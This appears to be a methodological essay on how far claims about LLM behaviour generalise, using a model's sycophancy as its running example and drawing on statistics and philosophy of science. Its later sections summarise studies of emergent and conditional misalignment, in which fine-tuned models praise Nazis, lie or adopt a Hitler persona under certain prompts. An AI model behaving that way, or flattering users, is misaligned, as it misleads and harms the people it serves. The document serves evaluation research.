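Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides up error in this way. It estimates separate variances for raters, questions and occasions, whereas older test theory had a single error term. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and model raters of a Chinese language exam. Researchers can use the estimated variances to project how precise other designs would be, which is called a decision study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands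 models recommend, proposes such a study to decide whether an audit needs more repeats or more models.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals can miss the true average too often when evaluators leave these variances out. Messing simulated samples of different sizes from 4,676 contests between chatbots, judged by models. The usual 95% interval, based on one judge and one wording of its instructions, covered the true average reasonably often with 100 contests but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

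The choice of judge was the largest source of variance in a safety benchmark. Differences between three judges, together with their interactions with items and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and gain only about 5% more.

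Wording also mattered little on the MMLU questions, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. But Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran on until they were cut off. Including the prompt and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%. Leaving it out makes sense for a test of knowledge, but a test of how a product performs for users who forget such instructions would have to include it.

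How much wording matters also depends on the behaviour. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in how original the models' output was but only 4% of the variation in how much they produced. A researcher therefore cannot take σ_w for M's agreement from a study of a different behaviour.

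Estimating σ_w also takes many wordings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from a wider universe of prompting strategies, but three values give only a very rough estimate of how much a universe varies. If the effects of three random wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ_w runs from about 5 to 63 points. With 50 wordings and the same standard deviation, it runs from about 8 to 12.5 points.

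When data are scarce, researchers can use results from all the wordings to help estimate the result for each one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, does this with multilevel models, which represent repeated runs within questions, questions within subjects, and so on. Through partial pooling, these models move each group's estimate part of the way towards the overall average, and further when the group has few data.

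For example, suppose M's effect averages 12 points across wordings, with a standard deviation of 10, and the measured effect for one wording is −4 points after 100 runs per arm. The standard error of that measurement is about 5.7 points. Partial pooling gives it a weight of 10²/(10² + 5.7²), or about 0.76, so the revised estimate is 12 + 0.76 × (−4 − 12), which is almost zero. The apparent reversal was therefore probably partly due to chance.

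Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional tests unreliable. The calculation also requires a prior, a statement of which values were plausible before the test. With five wordings, the prior for σ_w can noticeably affect the answer, so a researcher should report whether a different prior changes the conclusion.

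Official guidance has begun to distinguish a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, and illustrate their methods with 22 models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set, because the second comparison also accounts for the chance involved in which questions the benchmark included.

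### The mean, the share of reversals and the worst case

Knowing the mean effect precisely is not enough to determine how often a stated opinion lowers M's agreement. If the effect is normally distributed with a mean of 12 points and a standard deviation of 10, it is negative in about 11.5% of contexts. If the standard deviation is 20, it is negative in about 27%.

Other distributions with the same mean are worse. The effect could be 20 points in 80% of contexts and −20 in the rest. Or it could be 33 points in 40% of contexts and −2 in the other 60%. The opinion would then raise agreement on average but lower it in most contexts, so a claim about what happens "on average" is different from a claim about what happens "normally" in Schurz's sense.

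In Ball and colleagues' results, the average effect of a change goes in the opposite direction from its effect at some list lengths. When they raised each word's chance of being "mango" from 50% to 70%, GPT-4's accuracy fell by between 17 and 30 points for lists of 10, 15 and 20 words, but rose by 6.6 points for lists of 30 and 5 points for lists of 40. All five differences were statistically significant. The average over the five lengths is a fall of 10.8 points.

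The mean is still the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating how many more replies will side with users across all of a company's conversations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the software evalstats, reports means instead of medians partly because a median can mask extreme results. But someone who wants to rely on the direction of the effect in a new context needs to know the share of contexts in which the effect reverses.

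The most efficient way to estimate the mean is to use as many wordings as possible, even with only one run per arm for each. Counting reversals requires many runs per context, because the researcher must know the sign of the effect in each one. With a mean of 12, a standard deviation of 10 and 100 runs per arm in each context, noise would raise the share of contexts that look reversed from the true 11.5% to about 15%. A multilevel model can correct for this, but the result depends on the shape assumed for the distribution of effects.

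The worst case is the lowest effect in any context, however rare. A random sample can reveal a bad context but cannot establish that there is no worse one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem: harmful replies are so rare in well-trained models that ordinary sampling usually finds none, so the lower bound on their probability is zero. The paper's method finds a higher lower bound by steering the model towards harmful text.

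Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues on studies that use models to label data. They found that someone could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt for that purpose. Most of those effects would presumably keep their sign under a random choice of model and prompt, so the figure measures how many effects someone could reverse deliberately, not how often reversals happen.

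### No reversals in 60 contexts

Suppose the researcher draws 60 contexts at random and finds a positive effect in every one, with enough runs in each to be sure of the sign. Reversals may still exist. If a share r of all contexts are reversed, the chance of drawing none in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small r, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 60 contexts, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. If the true share were above 5%, the chance of seeing no reversals would be less than 5%. A bound of 1% requires 300 contexts, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. A single reversal among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%.

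The draws must be independent. If the 60 contexts are ten rewordings of each of six questions, and rewording never changes the sign, the researcher has in effect tested six contexts, and the bound is 39%. Contexts the researcher picked because they seemed typical do not support such a bound.

A bound of 5% can still allow many reversals. If M has a million conversations a month, stating an opinion could make M less likely to agree in up to 50,000 of them.

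Researchers who certify language models use the same reasoning. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a population of prompts and sampling from it at random. For example, to certify how a model handles long conversations, a program can link harmful questions with similar meanings into a network and draw random paths through it. Each path becomes one conversation. The program then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of conversations and how many had good outcomes. This interval extends the rule of three to samples that contain some failures.

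In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues gave the vision-language model Qwen-VL driving scenes with right turns in the rain, and found with high confidence that at least 90% of its responses were incorrect and unsafe. They argue that guarantees for large commercial models have to be statistical, because local failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs and methods that analyse a model's weights do not scale. A statistical guarantee of this kind can cover rewording and whole conversations, which erase-and-check cannot, but it bounds only how often failures occur.

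### Nobody knows the population

The company cannot draw at random from next month's conversations. It can draw from last month's, but users' habits change, and a new feature may bring in users who ask different questions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states that its certificates hold only if the model's weights, its system prompt, the way it generates text and the mix of prompts all stay the same between the test and deployment. If a change alters the distribution, the developer has to calculate the certificate again.

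A test population that someone constructed can also differ from the population the claim is about. Fifty wordings from a paraphrasing model are a sample of that model's paraphrases, not of what users write, so the standard error of 1.6 points would be correct only for the paraphrases.

Stating the population lets others check the claim, though it does not remove this uncertainty. If the researcher writes that M's effect averages 12 points over last month's conversations in English, a colleague can draw another sample and try to repeat the result. A company with mostly Spanish-speaking users can see that the claim does not cover them. If it knows how its mix of contexts differs from the test's, it may be able to reweight the results.

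Users who seek out unusual contexts are a harder problem. Suppose the effect reverses in 2% of contexts, and a user wants a version of M that resists opinions. If the user tries 50 random contexts, there is a 64% chance that the effect reverses in at least one of them. If the user then publishes the prompt, that context may become common, in which case the old average no longer applies.

One remedy is to define a population that includes hostile prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) does this for the privacy of personal data. It draws 300 prompts from a distribution meant to cover attacks and other contexts in which someone could make a request. It calls a prompt risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. For each of five models, it concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the hostile contexts are risky.

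That figure applies to the attacks the researchers included, in the proportions they chose. Real attackers will favour the prompts that work best and will invent others. If the company needs M's effect to stay positive even for such users, it has to search for the contexts where the effect is lowest, because neither the mean nor a 5% bound on reversals is enough.

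## Claims about tendencies, and the objection that they excuse every exception

A stated opinion can fail to change M's replies either because it has no influence in that context or because something else fully offsets its push towards agreement. Both cases count as zero in a population average. Someone who attributes a tendency to M claims that the push exists even when it has no visible effect.

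Mill argued in 1836 that scientific laws describe tendencies. A balloon that stays up looks like an exception to the law that heavy bodies fall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill replied that the real law is that heavy bodies tend to fall. The balloon has this tendency too, but the atmosphere also acts on it, according to a second law. On this view, laws have no exceptions, and apparent exceptions are cases where several laws apply at once.

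### From the laboratory to mixed situations

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright asked why scientists use laws outside the conditions in which they hold. Snell's law, for example, gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from one transparent material into another. It holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction, and most materials are not like that. She answered that an experiment that excludes other factors shows what one cause does by itself. The result is relevant to situations with other factors only if the cause has a fixed capacity that it carries from one situation to the next.

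If a stated opinion has such a capacity, a company can make use of the 12 points from a test without a system prompt, even though its own product has one. But the company also needs to know what happens when the opinion's push meets other pushes. In physics there are rules for this, as Hüttemann (2014) explains in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*. A molecule of carbon monoxide vibrates and rotates at the same time. Physicists describe its energy as if it only vibrated, then as if it only rotated, and add the two descriptions:

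H(molecule) = H(vibration) + H(rotation).

Each H is a formula from which physicists calculate the possible energies. Nobody can measure the energy levels of either motion alone, because the molecule always has both, but each contributes to the levels physicists observe. The rule for combining the two is part of quantum mechanics.

People who study prompts have no comparable rule. Suppose M favours renting in 40% of replies when the user gives no opinion, and in 52% when the user says "I think I should rent". A mortgage lender's system prompt, which asks M to mention the benefits of owning, lowers the 40% to 25%. If the two effects add up in percentage points, M will favour renting in 40 + 12 − 15 = 37% of replies when both are present. If they multiply the odds, the figure is about 35%. If the system prompt overrides the user's opinion, it is 25%.

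All three rules fit the rates measured so far. The researcher can find the right one for this pair by testing both factors together, but then no prediction is needed. The tendency helps with prediction only if one rule works for many pairs of factors, including pairs that nobody has tested. Adding percentage points is the simplest rule, but it assumes that the factors don't interact, and Parikh's results with reworded questions contradict that. Hüttemann accepts that exact rules probably don't exist outside fundamental physics, and argues that local rules of thumb would be enough.

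### A mechanism with unknown conditions

Strevens (2012) argues in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* that the hedge in "other things equal, printing money causes inflation" limits the claim to cases in which a particular causal mechanism runs unimpeded. A mechanism can fail because something it needs is missing, something interferes, or something later undoes its effect. For example, if people hoard the new money in mattresses, prices may not rise. Economists don't need to be able to list all these exceptions, because the nature of the mechanism determines what they are.

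Strevens imagines biologists who find a population of grey ravens and give up the claim that ravens are black. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black feathers. He expects them to conclude that the grey ravens never counted against the claim, which was about ravens' natural colouring. The claim could still have been false, because ravens might have turned out to be naturally grey, with an illness turning some of them black.

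A claim of this kind about M would be about whatever process raised agreement in the original test. For such a claim to be definite, Strevens requires a clear set of original examples and a fact about whether a new case involves the same mechanism. The test supplies the examples, but the second requirement is harder to meet because M's agreement might come partly from a trained habit of agreeing and partly from an inference that the user cannot afford to buy. If only one of these causes operates in a new context, it is unclear whether the mechanism is the same.

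A mechanism claim can also be true when the effect is rare. "Sperm fertilise eggs" is true on Strevens's account, though hardly any sperm do. He suggests adding a word such as "some" or "most" to show how often the unstated conditions hold. To choose that word for M, the researcher would need to sample contexts, as they would for a population claim.

For Strevens, a claim hedged with "other things equal" can still be false when it fails. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose. There is a mechanism that works as they described, provided that people's expectations of inflation stay constant. Strevens still counts the hypothesis as false, because it was about the mechanisms that drove actual post-war economies. Similarly, someone who claims that M agrees more with opinionated users in real products cannot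 defend the claim by citing a mechanism that works only without a system prompt.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AI researchers already separate what a model can do from what it does in a given test. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the prompt and the sampling settings. "Trying" means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task.

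Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for trying is to change the input. The output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. For example, suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's reply of 57 is correct, but it would also be 57 if the user had asked for 24 + 34, so it is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin recommend choosing such a test in advance, discarding the outputs that fail it and counting successes among the rest. They add that the result is less reliable when few outputs remain.

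On this account, other factors can mask a capability. If a perfect content filter blocks every harmful reply, the product as a whole cannot give one, but the model inside it can still generate one. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on people's preferences between replies often works in a similar way. It makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech, but the right prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

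The claim about M is about how much more often it sides with a user when the user states an opinion, so a prompt under which the effect disappears is part of the answer. A capability requires success under only some background conditions, so "it was prompted badly" can be a good answer to someone who reports a failure of a capability. The researcher also shouldn't discard the replies that the opposite opinion would not have changed, because all the remaining replies would then show the effect, however rare it was.

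### Looking inside the model

Harding and Sharadin point out that no behavioural test can distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs. To decide between them, a researcher may have to examine the model's internal states and intervene on them. Harding and Sharadin leave open whether "trying" corresponds to anything in those states.

For M, such evidence could help to distinguish a masked tendency from an absent one. Suppose researchers find a pattern in M's hidden states that grows stronger when the user states an opinion, and that suppressing this pattern removes the 12-point effect. They could look for the pattern in a context where the opinion has no effect on the replies. If it is as strong as before, something later in the computation is probably cancelling its effect. If it is missing, the opinion probably isn't pushing M towards agreement through this pattern.

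This evidence would not depend on the replies that the researchers are trying to explain, but the same pattern might do something else in another context, and M might have a second mechanism that makes it agree, which the researchers have not found. They would also need access to M's weights, which most customers of a commercial model lack. Even a complete description of the opinion's influence would not show how it combines with the influence of a system prompt.

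### The sceptics' case

Suppose the effect is zero in a new context, and the researcher says that something masked M's tendency but cannot identify it. The claim is then as empty as one hedged with "unless something interferes", because no result could count against it.

Earman and Roberts found no convincing account of what makes hedged laws true, what keeps them from being empty, or how evidence could confirm or disconfirm them. Hüttemann quotes their verdict, "a royal mess." In 2002, Earman, Roberts and Smith objected only to indefinite clauses, which nobody could write out in full. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer argued that biology and the higher-level sciences have no genuine laws of their own.

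In 1991, Schiffer argued against the idea that some set of further conditions would turn each hedged law into a strict one. A mental state, such as a desire, can take many physical forms, and Schiffer thought it highly unlikely that suitable conditions exist for every form. The argument also applies to M, because a user can state an opinion in countless sentences. Parikh's two ways of expressing a preference moved agreement in opposite directions, so conditions that guarantee the effect for one sentence may not do so for another.

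The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a law can still hold when some forms of a state lack such conditions, provided that those forms have them in many other laws. Mott showed in 1992 that this rule is too permissive. It would make "Other things equal, thirsty people eat salt" true, because thirst plays a part in many other laws.

Talking about tendencies does not by itself answer the sceptics. As Lipton pointed out in 1999, anyone who attributes a tendency must specify when it will show, which requires the same list of conditions that the hedge left out. Earman and Roberts add that a tendency that may or may not be dominant doesn't explain what happened.

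Hüttemann answers Lipton by requiring the absence of all other factors, whether they interfere or not. That condition is definite for a molecule, which physicists can at least describe in isolation. M cannot be isolated in this way, because it produces no advice without a prompt, somebody has to choose the prompt's words, and even an empty system prompt is a setting that may affect the result.

The researcher could end up like Lange's runner, who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile but adds a new condition after every failure, until the claim commits him to nothing. Lange doesn't think that scientists' hedges usually work this way. Scientists' training and practice determine which disturbances matter, namely those that are common and large enough for the purpose at hand. Economists who say that a rise in supply lowers prices, for example, need not add that this wouldn't happen if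 a comet destroyed all life on Earth.

This defence is weaker for language models. Researchers have studied them for only a short time, and the experiments with separators show that a disturbance few people would have thought to mention can be common and large. Readers therefore cannot rely on shared understanding to know what "unless something interferes" covers.

### An independent cause for each exception

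In 1995, Pietroski and Rey tried to save hedged laws by treating the hedge as a commitment, which they compared to a cheque. Whoever asserts "other things equal, As are Bs" promises that whenever an A is not a B, some factor explains why, and that there is evidence for this factor besides the failure itself. They also required that the law explain at least something, and that its terms be of a kind that can appear in laws.

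For M, this means that a researcher who says "something masked the tendency" must also say what masked it. The researcher could point, for instance, to an instruction in the system prompt to challenge every opinion, but would also have to point to other conversations in which the same instruction had removed the effect.

Earman and Roberts replied with a counterexample, the claim that, other things equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A copper ball conducts but a wooden one doesn't, and the molecular structure of wood explains this exception. Chemists can confirm that structure without testing whether the ball conducts. The claim therefore appears to meet the requirement that its exceptions have an independent explanation, even though being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

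Other philosophers found the same weakness. Woodward showed that "charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared" would pass for any value of n, because other forces can always explain a different rate. Schurz proved that the requirement amounts to little more than assuming that every event has a deterministic cause that someone can identify independently. A claim that M agrees more with users who have green eyes would pass too, as long as something else in the prompt explained each exception.

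The requirement covers why an exception occurred, but not whether the factor in the claim ever makes a difference. Hüttemann therefore adds that researchers must be able to vary the disturbance, by experiment or by calculation, and find out what would happen without it. He compares Newton's first law with an invented rival, "Every body rotates, unless forces compel it to change that state." Both allow exceptions when forces act, and nobody has observed a body free of all forces. But as physicists weaken the magnetic field around a charged object, its motion comes closer to a straight line at constant speed, not to rotation.

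Hüttemann also requires a check that the supposed connection exists. A copper ball conducts, but so does a copper cube, so the connection between roundness and conduction fails this check. For M, the researcher should delete the suspected instruction and run the prompt both with and without the opinion. If M favours renting more often after the deletion but the opinion still makes no difference, the instruction had lowered the baseline and was not masking an effect of the opinion.

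### "It was prompted badly"

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the test of M and finds an effect of 1 point instead of 12. The first team says the second prompted M badly, because its prompt asked for a one-word answer. The first team needs evidence for this beyond the small effect itself. It could add the same request to prompts that did show the effect and see whether the effect shrinks. It could also remove the request from the second laboratory's prompt and see whether the effect rises to 12 points. If both happen, the excuse is justified. If neither does, the failed replication counts against the original claim.

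The team should apply the same standard to its successes. If many of its own prompts asked for one-word answers and still showed the effect, it cannot call that request a fault only when the result is unwelcome. A success can also have an irrelevant cause. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes how Llama2-70B outperformed people and GPT-4 at recognising social blunders. It succeeded because it tended to answer that the speaker did not know something, and it kept doing so when the researchers changed the stories to imply that the speaker did know.

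Testing a prompt takes little effort, so a team can try many repairs and report only the one that works. If a stated opinion has no effect, and each repaired prompt has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of 20 prompts appears to restore the effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team should repeat the successful repair with fresh replies. It should also try the repair on other wordings, because a long enough search may find one wording with a real but atypical effect.

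A critic can check some excuses without relying on the failures they are meant to explain. Lin describes a dispute over a 2025 study in which Shojaee and colleagues gave models logic puzzles and attributed the models' failures to "fundamental barriers" in reasoning. Lawsen replied that the limit on output length had affected the Tower of Hanoi answers and that some versions of River Crossing had no solution. Moving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a full list for 15 discs has at least 32,767 moves, and a critic can compare its length with the limit. A mathematician can prove that a version of River Crossing is impossible. But these excuses cover only the affected puzzles and do not show that the models could solve the others.

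Changing the question can also provide the evidence. According to Lin, GPT-4 gave noncommittal answers when researchers asked whether a character in a story knew something, but it answered correctly when they asked whether the character more likely knew or did not know. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had an ability the first question did not reveal, but it does not excuse a failed prediction about how GPT-4 answers the first question.

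Even a justified excuse narrows the claim about M, which then no longer covers prompts that ask for one-word answers. After several such exceptions, each supported by good evidence, the claim may be true but cover few of the prompts that people use.

### Claiming only what was seen

A researcher persuaded by the sceptics can report only what happened: "With this exact wording and this version of M, stating the opinion raised agreement by 12 points." Lin recommends such claims when nobody has shown that a result holds for other wordings. This advice is part of his Dual-Validity framework, which combines two sets of standards from psychology. Test designers ask whether a score measures what it is supposed to, and experimenters ask whether a manipulation caused a result and how far the result extends. Under this framework, more ambitious claims need more evidence of both kinds.

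Lin's opening example shows the value of this caution. A study of moral dilemmas reported that GPT models, like people, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. Oh and Demberg then found that many of these preferences reversed when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A claim limited to the original labels would still have been true.

The narrow claim specifies the prompt, settings and version, so if another laboratory uses the same ones and finds no effect, nobody can object that it prompted model M badly. The original result may still have been a fluke, or the two laboratories may have judged the replies differently, but they can check both possibilities.

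But they can check it only while they have access to the same model. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that many reports of language models reasoning or making discoveries are not scientific claims, because nobody can refute them. Vendors keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Readers often don't receive the full record of what the scientists typed or how many attempts failed, and they can't search the training data to see whether a supposed discovery was already in it. Mossel wants the training method, the data, the model and the complete transcript to be public.

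The training data matter less for the claim about M, because it doesn't depend on whether M's advice is original. But once the vendor withdraws the version, even a precisely worded claim becomes a report about the past that readers must take on trust.

Lin also warns that evidence about a model's consistency stops applying when a new version is released. If the researcher follows this strictly, they can't use the 12 points to predict how the next release will behave, or how the model will respond to any prompt that differs by a word.

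The narrow claim protects the researcher from error but doesn't reduce the company's risk, because the company still has to decide whether to use M. If the researcher makes no prediction, someone at the company who knows less about the test will make one, probably by assuming that the 12 points carry over.

Under Lin's framework, researchers can make broader claims once they have shown that a result holds across different wordings. Before then, they can report the 12-point effect as a finding and predict, for example, an effect of at least 5 points for other wordings of the opinion. They should state in advance which exceptions the prediction allows, such as system prompts that ask M to challenge the user. If the effect then disappears under an ordinary rewording, the prediction was wrong, but the original report may still be right.

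## Whether a claim survives fine-tuning and new model versions

Suppose the company fine-tunes M on 6,000 of its own customer-service conversations and calls the result M2. One question is whether a stated opinion still raises agreement by 12 points in M2. A separate question is whether something in the conversations, such as flattering replies, made M2 more agreeable than it would otherwise have been.

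For the first question, x is still the opinion in the prompt, and the model's weights are among the conditions that have changed. For the second, x describes the training data, with x = 1 if the training replies flatter the customer and x = 0 if they do not. The "other things" are then the base model (the model before fine-tuning), the amount and format of the data, and the training settings.

### Repeating the prompt test on the fine-tune

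The company can answer the first question by running the original test on M2. With 1,000 replies for each rate, the margin of error on the change in the effect from M to M2 is about 6 points. A fall from 12 points to 3 would exceed that margin, but a fall to 8 could be chance.

Skipping the test would be risky, because a prompt can affect one fine-tune strongly and another not at all. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times with the same settings and the same data, which included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. During training they used the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping it would explain the odd answers and stop the model from adopting the persona elsewhere. This mostly worked in nine of the ten fine-tunes when they were tested without a system prompt. The team then tested those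 nine with other system prompts. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of replies.

That training tied a behaviour to a prompt, which customer-service data may not do. In another of the team's experiments, several harmless system prompts did not make GPT-4.1 give harmful answers, either before or after fine-tuning on ordinary, secure code. Neither experiment started with an effect like M's and tested whether it survived fine-tuning, so they give no estimate of how often such an effect survives.

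If the company will use only M2, it needs to test only M2. A claim that the effect survives fine-tuning on customer-service data in general would require testing several fine-tunes.

### Insecure code and its two controls

The best-known test of a claim about training data is of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with replies that contained security flaws the users had not asked for and the replies did not mention. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

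How often it did so depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that the original team selected afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Any fine-tuning might have caused broad misalignment, so a comparison with the original GPT-4o would not have shown that the insecure code was responsible. Betley and colleagues therefore made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

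The second control is more informative because its replies contain the same insecure code, so learning to write such code is not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind a reply, and that a legitimate request makes this intention no longer seem malicious. But the requests also differ in wording, so the control does not completely isolate the effect of intention.

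Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on this control can also give misaligned answers, depending on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it seven times and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they surrounded the same questions with text about preparing class materials for "legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that text. For GPT-4o trained on the control, the rate with the classroom text was only 0.3%.

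Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat data can hide misalignment in the same way. After training on a mixture that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when simply asked the questions, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. The measured effect of the training data depends on the test prompt, so a claim that a dataset is harmless has to state the prompts used to test it.

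### What the two fine-tunes must share

To find out whether flattering replies made M2 more agreeable, the company needs a second fine-tune with the flattery removed and everything else the same. Follow-up work on emergent misalignment shows how much has to be kept the same.

The base model has to match because the same data affect different models differently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code both times. By contrast, fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models tested. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how well aligned a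 fine-tuned model's answers would be from the hidden states that the questions produced before fine-tuning.

The amount of training matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during 40 training steps. After eight steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task, but it did not become significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code until later. If the company trained on 6,000 flattering conversations but could find only 1,000 neutral ones, the difference in training length alone could produce a difference in agreement.

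The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, could also affect the result. When Schreiber and Goldstein reduced it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, the misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

Format can mislead researchers who look only at the content of training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. Just 40 examples of sound advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model no longer resisted the second round.

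Conditions can also differ in how researchers produce the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than insecure code. The paper attributes this to the shared process that generated the advice, not to anything special about code.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) matched most of these factors at once. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control with the same prompts, settings and seed but harmless replies. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is good evidence that the replies caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

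They also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy. They found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which kinds had increased, so a single misalignment score would be a poor substitute for measuring how often M2 agrees with users.

The company could keep its customers' questions and rewrite the replies without the flattery, at about the same length. If flattering replies are naturally longer, the rewritten ones will need some padding, which makes the comparison slightly artificial. Even perfectly matched replies would show the effect of flattery only for this base model, amount of data and learning rate. With another learning rate the effect might be much smaller, as it was for GPT-4o.

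### Ten thousand replies from one training run

Fine-tuning software uses random numbers to shuffle the training examples and often to set the starting values of newly added weights. These random numbers are generated from an initial number called a seed, so two runs with different seeds produce different models from the same data.

Suppose the company trains one model on flattering replies and one on neutral replies, then collects 10,000 answers from each. It will know the two rates of agreement very precisely, but it has tried each kind of data only once. More answers would only make the comparison of these two models more precise, as with the few nouns and verbs in Coleman's thought experiment. To learn how the kind of data affects agreement, the company needs more training runs.

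Let the rate of agreement vary by 5 points (standard deviation) between runs that differ only in their seed, and let both rates be near 40%. With 10,000 answers for each kind of data, sampling contributes a standard error of only 0.7 points to the difference. The total depends on how many runs supply the answers:

- 1 run for each kind of data, with 10,000 answers per run: √(2 × 5² + 0.7²) ≈ 7.1 points
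- 10 runs for each kind of data, with 1,000 answers per run: √(2 × 5²/10 + 0.7²) ≈ 2.3 points

With a standard error of 7.1 points, a difference of 12 points could easily be due to chance. The company wouldn't know this, because one run of each kind gives no estimate of how much runs vary.

Variation between seeds is often large enough to matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five fine-tunes that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness above the base model's level in every case, so that conclusion did not depend on the seed, but a comparison between two datasets whose scores differed by 0.05 might have.

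*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially treated any difference in score between two training recipes as real. Repeated runs of one recipe then varied roughly twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest, a spread the paper calls a "noise floor". *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which examined how random seeds affect models' cognitive biases, notes that researchers rarely compare runs with several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

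A very small p-value doesn't show that an effect will hold across fine-tuning runs if the test treats individual answers, rather than runs, as the samples. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests of Qwen3-30B-Base, insecure code worsened alignment by 1.00 on a ten-point scale with one seed (p < 0.001). With the other seed, the difference was 0.34 and not significant. The first result is strong evidence that the two fine-tuned models it compared differed, but much weaker evidence about how insecure code affects Qwen3-30B-Base in general.

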